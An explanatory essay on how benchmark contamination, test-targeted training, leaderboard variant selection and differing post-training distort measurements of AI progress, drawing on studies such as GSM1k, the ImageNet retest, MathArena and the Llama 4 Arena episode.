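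The team then checked whether the two tests matched. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models released before GSM8K also scored about the same on both tests, but this check is weak because one of them solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

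Some models did much worse on the new problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families also scored lower. The strongest models dropped little or not at all. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old test and 92.9% on the new one, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. For a model scoring near 80%, the standard error of the difference was about 1.6 points, so a single gap of less than 3 points could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when a whole family of models has gaps in the same direction, especially if other models show none.

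Strong models may have had no gap because their developers removed test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve the problems even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

An earlier study of image recognition shows how hard it is to make a new test as difficult as the old one. ImageNet is a set of labelled photographs that researchers long used to compare programs that recognise objects. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers similar instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but the models' ranking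 hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues divide such a gap into three parts: overfitting to the old test, a difference in difficulty, and chance. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain only about a point. To test the effect of difficulty, they built three versions of the new test. All three contained correctly labelled photographs, but they differed in how consistently labellers had agreed that a photograph showed the object. Compared with the original test, average scores were 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. The choice of version therefore changed scores by about 14 points, more than the gap itself, and they concluded that slightly harder photographs were the main cause.

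A twin takes less work to make if it changes existing tasks instead of replacing them. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may overstate the effect of familiarity with the original tasks, because the changes could also have made the tasks harder.

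### Using questions that appeared after training

A model can't have memorised a question written after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench applies this principle to dated programming problems. If a model does much better on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, contamination is one possible reason.

Another possible reason is that the newer problems are harder. *AlgoBench* (2026) helps separate the two explanations. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, a drop of 18.6 points. On newly made variants of the same problems, its scores work out at 44.2% and 40.7%, a drop of only 3.5 points. If the 2024 problems had simply been harder, their variants should have been harder too. Memorisation of the older problems therefore plausibly explains most of the 18.6-point drop. It probably doesn't explain the whole 38-point gap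 between the 2020 problems and their variants, and the variants may just be harder, because the gap was still 23 points for 2024, when GPT-4o had probably seen few of the originals.

If a model's scores don't drop on problems released after its training cutoff, that doesn't prove the test is free of contamination. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop after their cutoffs. *Test of Time* (2025) used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the drop disappeared. An evaluator who saw only the results on the rewritten problems would have missed the signs of contamination in the originals.

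A drop can also appear without contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the outcomes, but four of the five did significantly better on the older half. A model's training data is more informative about events close to its cutoff, and it goes out of date. The same problem affects *LiveMedBench* (2026), in which 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoffs. Contamination may have raised the earlier scores, but medical knowledge also changes. Mathematics is less exposed to this problem because correct answers stay correct.

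Zhang and Stadie's remedy is to compare the model with a control whose training ended before any of the questions appeared. Suppose a model scores 15 points lower on questions from after its cutoff than on earlier ones, and the control scores 9 points lower on the same later questions. The estimated inflation from contamination is 15 − 9 = 6 points. The method assumes that, without contamination, both models' scores would have fallen equally. If the control is too weak to do well on either set, its score will fall too little, making the estimate too high.

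### Tests that are renewed over time

Mathematics contests provide new questions every year, and MathArena runs models on them soon after each contest. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school contest with 30 questions a year. They used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than this adjustment predicted, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest that is probably less common in training data.

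This is good evidence of contamination, but the samples are small. For a model that scored 80.8% on AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues give an interval of plus or minus 7 points, calculated as if the model's four answers to each question were independent. If the four answers to each question were all right or all wrong, the interval would be plus or minus 14 points. All the models also answered the same 30 questions, so an unusual set could shift all their scores together. Even new contests may include problems that are not completely new. The team found similar versions of 8 of the AIME 2025 problems online, compared with 1 from HMMT.

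New contests also show large real gains. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update on MathArena, reports that the best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, while GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad. Each olympiad has only six problems, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance or memorisation.

A test can saturate even when its questions are new. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 editions of both AIME and HMMT, so MathArena has added questions drawn from the abstracts of new research papers. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on those. The lower score reflects harder questions, not a decline in ability.

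In software, SWE-rebench collects recent bug reports and their fixes from public projects. The *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks, with new ones every month. The monthly batches are small. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* report for February 2026 covers 57 tasks, on which the top six models scored between 60.9% and 65.3%.

With 57 tasks, the standard error of a single SWE-rebench score near 65% is about 6.3 points, so a spread of nearly six points among models could easily be chance. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports such a spread among six leading models, compared with 1.3 points for the same models on SWE-bench Verified, and makes too much of it by suggesting that contamination explains the change.

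### Keeping a test private

With a private test, evaluators can give the same questions to every generation of models, so the scores stay comparable for years. But to test a company's model, they usually have to send the questions to the company, which could keep them. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on GSM1k, but held back a few extra problems in case it leaked. They also promised to release the test by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%.

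Keeping test questions private makes other faults harder to find. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify results on private tests such as FrontierMath, and that the owners may give some organisations access but not others. Outsiders can't easily check the answer keys either. Epoch AI found FrontierMath's many faulty problems through its own review.

### Constant and widening gaps

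The size of the gap between old and fresh scores doesn't show whether a trend is sound. For that, an analyst needs to know how the gap changes from one generation of models to the next, because

gain on the old test = gain on the fresh test + widening of the gap.

Suppose three generations of models score 40%, 52% and 64% on a public test, and all three then take the same set of fresh questions. Here are two possible results:

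| Generation | Public test | Fresh test, case A | Gap | Fresh test, case B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 38% | 2 points |
| Second | 52% | 37% | 15 points | 46% | 6 points |
| Third | 64% | 49% | 15 points | 50% | 14 points |

In case A, the gap between public and fresh scores is large but constant. The fresh questions may be harder, or contamination may have raised all three public scores equally. Either way, the models gained 12 points per generation on both tests, so the measured rate of improvement is reliable.

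In case B, the gap between public and fresh test scores is always smaller than in case A, but it widens. Gains on the fresh test fall from 8 points to 4, while gains on the public test stay at 12, so two thirds of the last public gain did not carry over to new questions. Contamination or practice on that type of test has hidden a slowdown.

A gap in percentage points can also widen just because the fresh test is harder. If it is harder by one unit of log-odds, models that score 4.7%, 11.9% and 26.9% on the old test will score 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9% on the fresh one. The gap grows from 2.9 to 7.2 to 15.0 points without any contamination. Near the top of the scale, the same difference in difficulty makes the gap shrink, which could conceal contamination. An analyst should therefore also check the gap in log-odds, which in this example is always one unit.

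Three pairs of real models show how this works in practice. The coding scores come from Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, who tested the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025:

| Models and tests | Old test | Fresh test | Change in gap, points | Change in gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
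| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, GSM8K and GSM1k | 76.0% to 93.1% | 75.0% to 92.9% | −0.8 | −0.02 |
| AlexNet to PNASNet, ImageNet and its retest | 56.5% to 82.9% | 44.0% to 72.2% | −1.8 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December to March, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench | 35.2% to 39.7% | 21.9% to 21.3% | +5.1 | +0.23 |

The gap on GSM8K barely changed, so contamination didn't create the rise in OpenAI's scores. It didn't hide a slowdown either, because progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was small on both the old test and the new one. GPT-4, which came between the two models in the table, scored 91.1% on the old test and 92.3% on the new one. The tests were close to saturation by then.

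How well gains on ImageNet carried over to a new test depends slightly on the scale. Across all the models they tested, Recht and colleagues found that each percentage point gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, the opposite of what growing overfitting would produce. In log-odds, PNASNet's gain over AlexNet was about a tenth smaller on the new test than on the old. This could be because the photographs varied more widely in difficulty in one test than in the other, and most of the progress was real on either scale. Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same amount, but that would not change the 1.1 ratio.

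The DeepSeek result is consistent with a hidden slowdown. The newer version gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test whose solutions some later models have memorised, and nothing on the fresh tasks. The change in the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain it. But that figure excludes the error from the choice of tasks, and the published percentages imply only about 105 fresh ones. The newer version did gain 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025, but it came out in March and may have seen them. Two releases three months apart are not enough to establish a trend.

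Detecting a widening gap takes many questions, because the calculation combines the errors of four scores. If two models score near 50% on an old test of 500 questions and a fresh test of 100, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 7.7 points when their answers are not paired by question. The gap would have to widen by about 15 points for the change to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers would reduce the standard error, but a batch of 57 tasks would still be too small to detect most changes.

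For a reliable result, evaluators should test every model generation on the same large set of questions, all written after the newest model's training cutoff. If they test each model only on questions from its own year, they can't separate progress from changes in the questions' difficulty. Even with a shared set, older models will be at a disadvantage in subjects where knowledge dates quickly, which can make progress look faster than it was.

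## Checking whether models were trained for the test

Testing a model on new questions can reveal that it has memorised old ones, but not that its developer trained it for questions of that kind. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented word problems in the style of GSM8K, the model's scores will rise on both GSM8K and GSM1k, a newly written test in the same style. The gap between the two scores will stay near zero, even if the model is no better at any other mathematics.

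*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchmaxxing" to mean optimising for a benchmark without seeing its test questions. This is hard to separate from ordinary development because most training improves both the underlying skill and test-taking. If a model learns chemistry, it will do better on a chemistry exam and also in a laboratory, so its score shouldn't be discounted. But if it learns how exam writers word their wrong options, it will do better only on exams. Only gains of this second kind, which don't carry over to other uses of the skill, can hide a slowdown.

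### How scores rise without leaked questions

The most direct way to train a model for a test is to train it on similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives examples from developers' own reports. The makers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures by testing candidates on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text.

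Developers also choose between versions of a model. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. That is 4.4 points for a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The real figure is somewhat lower because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions.

A developer can also tune the prompt and scaffold to a particular grader. Ho and colleagues excluded benchmark-specific scaffolds from their data, partly because models optimised for one benchmark could get an unrepresentative ability estimate.

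In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This method is easiest to use when a program can check the answers, and benchmark makers also prefer such tasks. Developers therefore train models hardest in mathematics and programming, which many of the best-known benchmarks test. Average scores on those benchmarks can then rise faster than models' ability at work that is harder to grade.

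### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect or forbid training for the test. They compare the practice to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude. Similarly, the researchers propose giving each language model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

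They tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that date, developers' reports had begun to mention practices like the ones above. To compare the two groups at equal pretraining compute, they fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which models begin to beat chance, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The advantage of the newer models is θ, which came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

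They then fine-tuned all the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the advantage on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models. These copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Further training of both the copies and the originals removed the difference.

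On MMLU, most of newer models' advantage seems to have come from the format. Evaluators normally list four options and ask for a letter. Under a second method, which picks the answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, newer models had no significant lead. ARC and HellaSwag normally use this second method, and newer models had no advantage on them until the team reformatted the questions as multiple choice. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

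The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model to reason through word problems, and the newer models may already have learned this from similar data. Their 19-point lead would then have been a real gain in skill, which the older models could match with the same training. Equal scores after equal preparation show that task-specific data can close a gap, but the gap may still have been real.

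The adjustment greatly reduces estimates of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve of the best score at each level of compute and measured how far it had risen since November 2023. After the fine-tuning, the rise was about a sixth as large. This measures progress per unit of compute, so the best models could still have been improving substantially because developers were also using more compute. All the models were open and from 2024 or earlier.

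Unequal preparation can also create a false plateau, because a model's unfamiliarity with the task can hide what it has learned. Before fine-tuning, every model in the Pythia family did no better than chance on these tests, so size seemed to make no difference. After fine-tuning, the models improved with scale much as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families did. Across the older models, fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples cut the compute needed to beat chance on MMLU by a factor of about 17.

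A weakness of the method is that its results depend on the practice examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the source. They propose reinforcement learning on the test itself. The model first practises on one question with its answer, then on the test's questions without their answers, earning a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. When they trained models on half of the questions, scores on the other half were almost the same, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions.

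Developers had reported that specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, beat the original by an average of 27 points. When all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. The preparation may have taught the base model some of what the others had already learned. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, which is good evidence of a real gain in mathematical reasoning.

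### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. Anyone can type in a request, compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score on which a lead of d points means a

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

chance of winning a vote. A lead of 17 points, for example, means winning 52% of the time.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. That score came from an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta had released.

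LMArena published more than 2,000 contests from its site involving a Llama 4 model from Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's replies were longer than its rivals' and used more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd.

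heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Meta said that it tests many versions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a January 2026 interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

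Meta's progress looks smaller on ECI, a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page gives the standard version a score of 132, which ranked 15th of 101 models at its release. An open model that Meta had released in July 2024 scored 128. The frontier rose by about 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. At that rate, it would have risen roughly 12 points in the time Meta took to gain 4. Maverick was not Meta's largest model, so the comparison understates what the company could do. But someone who followed Meta only through the Arena would have thought it was close to the frontier.

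### The best of many private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that in the three months before the Llama 4 release, Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena and Google had tested 10. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the best score.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether submitting a model to LMArena more than once can improve its ranking, using two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly objected that the two results are within each other's margin of error, since the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. But a company that publishes only the higher of two such scores still gets a better ranking from this noise.

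The size of the advantage depends on the number of variants and on how many votes each one gets. For equally good variants, a rough calculation gives:

| Variants tested | Expected boost, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |
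| 100 | 2.51 | 28 points | 16 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the boost at about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table. LMArena adds that the boost fades as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger boosts, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena is right that these figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which was an arbitrary choice. For the best of 10 variants to gain 100 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65.

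Luck of this kind can't keep scores rising for long. With 1,000 votes per variant, a company gains 22 points by going from one variant to 27, but only 6 more by going from 27 to 100.

When variants really differ, the boost from choosing the best one doesn't fade. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument is fair if voters prefer the more capable model, but weak if they mostly prefer longer replies and emoticons.

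The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which develops Aya, say only a few favoured companies knew about it. LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may submit variants. It promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply did not address the incentive to submit many variants and publish only the best.

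Companies also receive the requests that users send to their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this by fine-tuning three copies of one model on different mixtures of data:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult Arena requests, and another language model judges the answers. LMArena objects that this differs from the Arena, where people vote. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's rankings closely match the Arena's, but rankings that match for ordinary models may not match for models trained on Arena data. These models did not gain on MMLU, so they did not improve at everything. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, however, and doesn't show whether they became better at conversations outside the Arena.

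### Signs that targeting hides a slowdown

When outsiders don't know how a model was trained, they have to look for patterns in its scores, such as a score much higher than the model's general ability predicts. Suppose a model's results on other tests put its ability at 2.0 in Ho and colleagues' units, and a famous coding benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2. The predicted score is 50%. If the model scores 70%, it performs as though its ability were 0.42 units higher, which is about nine months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The analyst has to leave the suspect benchmark out when estimating ability, because including it would shrink the difference.

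A high score of this kind may just mean the model is good at coding. The analyst can check this by looking at its scores on lesser-known coding tests. If those are also higher than predicted, the model probably specializes in coding. If only the score on the famous test is higher than predicted, and the gap grows with each new model, gains on that test probably overstate progress in coding.

Ho and colleagues looked for such a pattern across the industry. They compared nine benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with ten on which none had, all created since 2024. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (average p-value 0.22).

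This is some, but not strong, evidence against widespread targeting. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect, and an average over many models can hide a few extreme cases. A published score is also only a rough sign that developers trained for a test. Most importantly, the comparison measures how large the gap is, not whether it is growing.

New tests of the same skill are only useful if several models take both the old test and the new one. Terminal-Bench tests whether models can complete tasks at a computer's command line. Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* page reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on version 2.1. Terminal-Bench reports a score of 21.1% on version 3.0 for the same model and agent software. Version 3.0's makers set out to find the hardest tasks they could, so the 58-point drop is little help in judging whether the model was trained for version 2.1.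 An analyst would need to know whether models that gained a lot on the old version also gained on the new one.

It can also help to look at progress on a test that developers have ignored. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures that lean towards mathematics and coding, but not on WeirdML V2, whose unusual format has not been a focus of recent training.

### When targeted training transfers

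Developers can reply that training for a test often teaches something useful. The fine-tuning that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for MMLU also equalised the scores of newer and older models on multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so what the older models learned was not specific to MMLU. Mathematics offers stronger evidence, since developers have trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, and models have also improved greatly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems were new and required full proofs.

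How far a gain transfers is therefore something to measure, not assume. The cleanest way is an experiment like Singh and colleagues', with copies of a model that differ only in the amount of targeted data. But it should include tests at increasing distances from the target, such as new questions in the same format, the same skill in another format, and real work that uses the skill. For released models, an analyst can compare the gains of two generations across such tests. Here are two possible results for a pair of coding models, with gains in log-odds in brackets:

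| Test | Skill transfers | Gain is specific to the format |
|---|---|---|
| Famous benchmark | 50% to 70% (0.85) | 50% to 70% (0.85) |
| New tasks in the same format | 45% to 64% (0.78) | 45% to 63% (0.73) |
| Little-known test in another format | 30% to 47% (0.73) | 30% to 32% (0.09) |

An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the first two rows, so a newly written twin isn't enough. In the third row, the newer model keeps most of its gain in one case and loses nearly all of it in the other. But a model could also lose its gain without having been trained for the test, if the little-known test needs some other skill that neither model has. The analyst should therefore check that earlier generations improved on both tests together.

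Little-known tests also tend to be small. If scores rose from 30% to 47% on a test with 74 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 3.0, the standard error of the rise would be about 8 points in an unpaired comparison. A rise of that size would suggest some transfer, but an analyst would need several such tests to tell whether the transfer was half or complete.

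## Comparing models whose post-training differs

Two released models can score differently on a sound test for reasons unrelated to pretraining, such as their post-training, how long they reason before answering, which tools they can use and how evaluators prompt them. Developers usually change several of these at once, so the score gap between two released models doesn't show how much a larger pretraining run helped.

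Suppose a developer makes a smaller and a larger pretraining run, and could give each model either light or heavy post-training:

| | Light post-training | Heavy post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pretraining run | 32% | 40% |
| Larger pretraining run | 36% | 48% |

If the developer releases the smaller model with heavy post-training and then the larger one with light post-training, the score falls from 40% to 36%. Observers may conclude that more pretraining has stopped helping, although the larger model scores 4 points higher when both have light post-training and 8 points higher when both have heavy post-training. If the developer instead releases the smaller model with light post-training and then the larger one with heavy post-training, the score rises by 16 points. Observers may credit the whole gain to pretraining, which would have added only 4 points by itself.

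To isolate the effect of pretraining, an analyst needs scores for two different base models that received the same post-training. Isolating the effect of post-training requires scores for one base model that was post-trained in two different ways. Public releases rarely provide either pair of scores.

### One base model with different post-training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released four models built on one base model within about five months. Epoch AI's ECI table from September 2026 gives these scores:

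| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 | 134.0 to 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0 to 143.4 |

R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher without any increase in pretraining scale. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 11 points. At their average pace of 14 points a year, the best reasoning models took nearly six months to gain 6.6 points.

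R1 is a reasoning model, so it differs from V3 in thinking time as well as training. The updated V3 is not a reasoning model but scored 4 points above the original, which suggests that training alone accounts for part of the gain, although the intervals overlap. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gives a similar result to the first DeepSeek pair. Of the two versions released in July 2025, "Instruct", which answers directly, scored 139.0, and "Thinking", which reasons first, scored 144.8.

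The 6.6 points came without more pretraining, but they may still have depended on the pretraining DeepSeek had already done. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this kind of dependence in models with 100 million parameters. They generated arithmetic word problems, which let them control exactly what each model was trained on at each stage. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with problems of varying difficulty.

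Reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve problems with 2 to 10 operations on the first attempt, but it didn't increase the share of these problems they solved at least once in 128 attempts. It did increase that share for problems with 11 to 20 operations, provided that the training problems were just beyond what the model had mastered.

In another experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how often a second type of story appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skills to these stories when they made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. So a small change in pretraining data determined whether the same post-training worked.

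### The same post-training on different base models

Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 together in July 2024, with broadly the same training recipe. Epoch AI lists their training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

| Model | Training compute | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 |
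| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

The score rises by 10.1 points from the smallest model to the middle one, with 8.75 times the compute, or 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. It rises by 3.5 points from the middle model to the largest, with six times the compute, or 4.5 points per tenfold increase. The estimated return more than halves, but the true returns could easily have been equal. By the same rough calculation as before, the interval runs from about 2 to 21 points for the first gain and from about −1 to 9 for the second. The comparison also assumes that an ECI point represents the same amount of ability at 120 as at 127.

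An experimenter can train many more models than a company releases. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because it is cheap to train on and every move can be checked. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of written-out move sequences, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. In all they compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Their results fit the formula

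score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where L is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen), C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f turns the loss into a score at the reference amount, and g is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount and 0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster, because g grew with the amount of data. The invented table above shows the same pattern, with the larger pretraining run adding 4 points after light post-training and 8 after heavy. If this pattern holds for frontier models, comparing two of them before any reasoning training understates the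 benefit of the larger pretraining run.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They saved 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining and gave each the same post-training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used the same design with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It trained them on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and used a curve fitted to the smaller models to predict how efficiently the largest would learn.

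These models are all far smaller than frontier models. The ceiling effect also appeared on easy puzzles in the chess study, so Shen and colleagues fitted the formula only to harder puzzles.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model, a few months after press reports that pretraining had hit a wall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found it disappointing and took it as support for those reports. Four OpenAI models from that period scored as follows on the ECI:

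| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, last version | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 134.7 to 139.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1, but only o1 is a reasoning model. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, using an extra 1 to 30% of GPT-4o's training compute. If so, comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 is like comparing a smaller training run after heavy post-training with a larger one after light post-training. GPT-4o is a better match for GPT-4.5, which scored 8.3 points higher, with a rough 90% interval of 5 to 13 points.

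Models with different post-training can rank differently from one test to another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA (71.4% to 53.6%) and on AIME 2024, a mathematics test (36.7% to 9.3%), but that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored higher than both, with 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on AIME. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 38.2% and o3-mini only 15%. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini only on mathematics would miss the larger model's advantage in factual knowledge.

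Whether 8 points was a good return depends on how much more compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, placed the model at the "next order of magnitude" and said its results matched the company's projections. A page of notes titled *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump".

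Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. On these assumptions, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of about 12, which implies a return of 7.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. The factor could be as low as 2.5, which would imply a return of 21 points, or as high as 57, which would imply 5.

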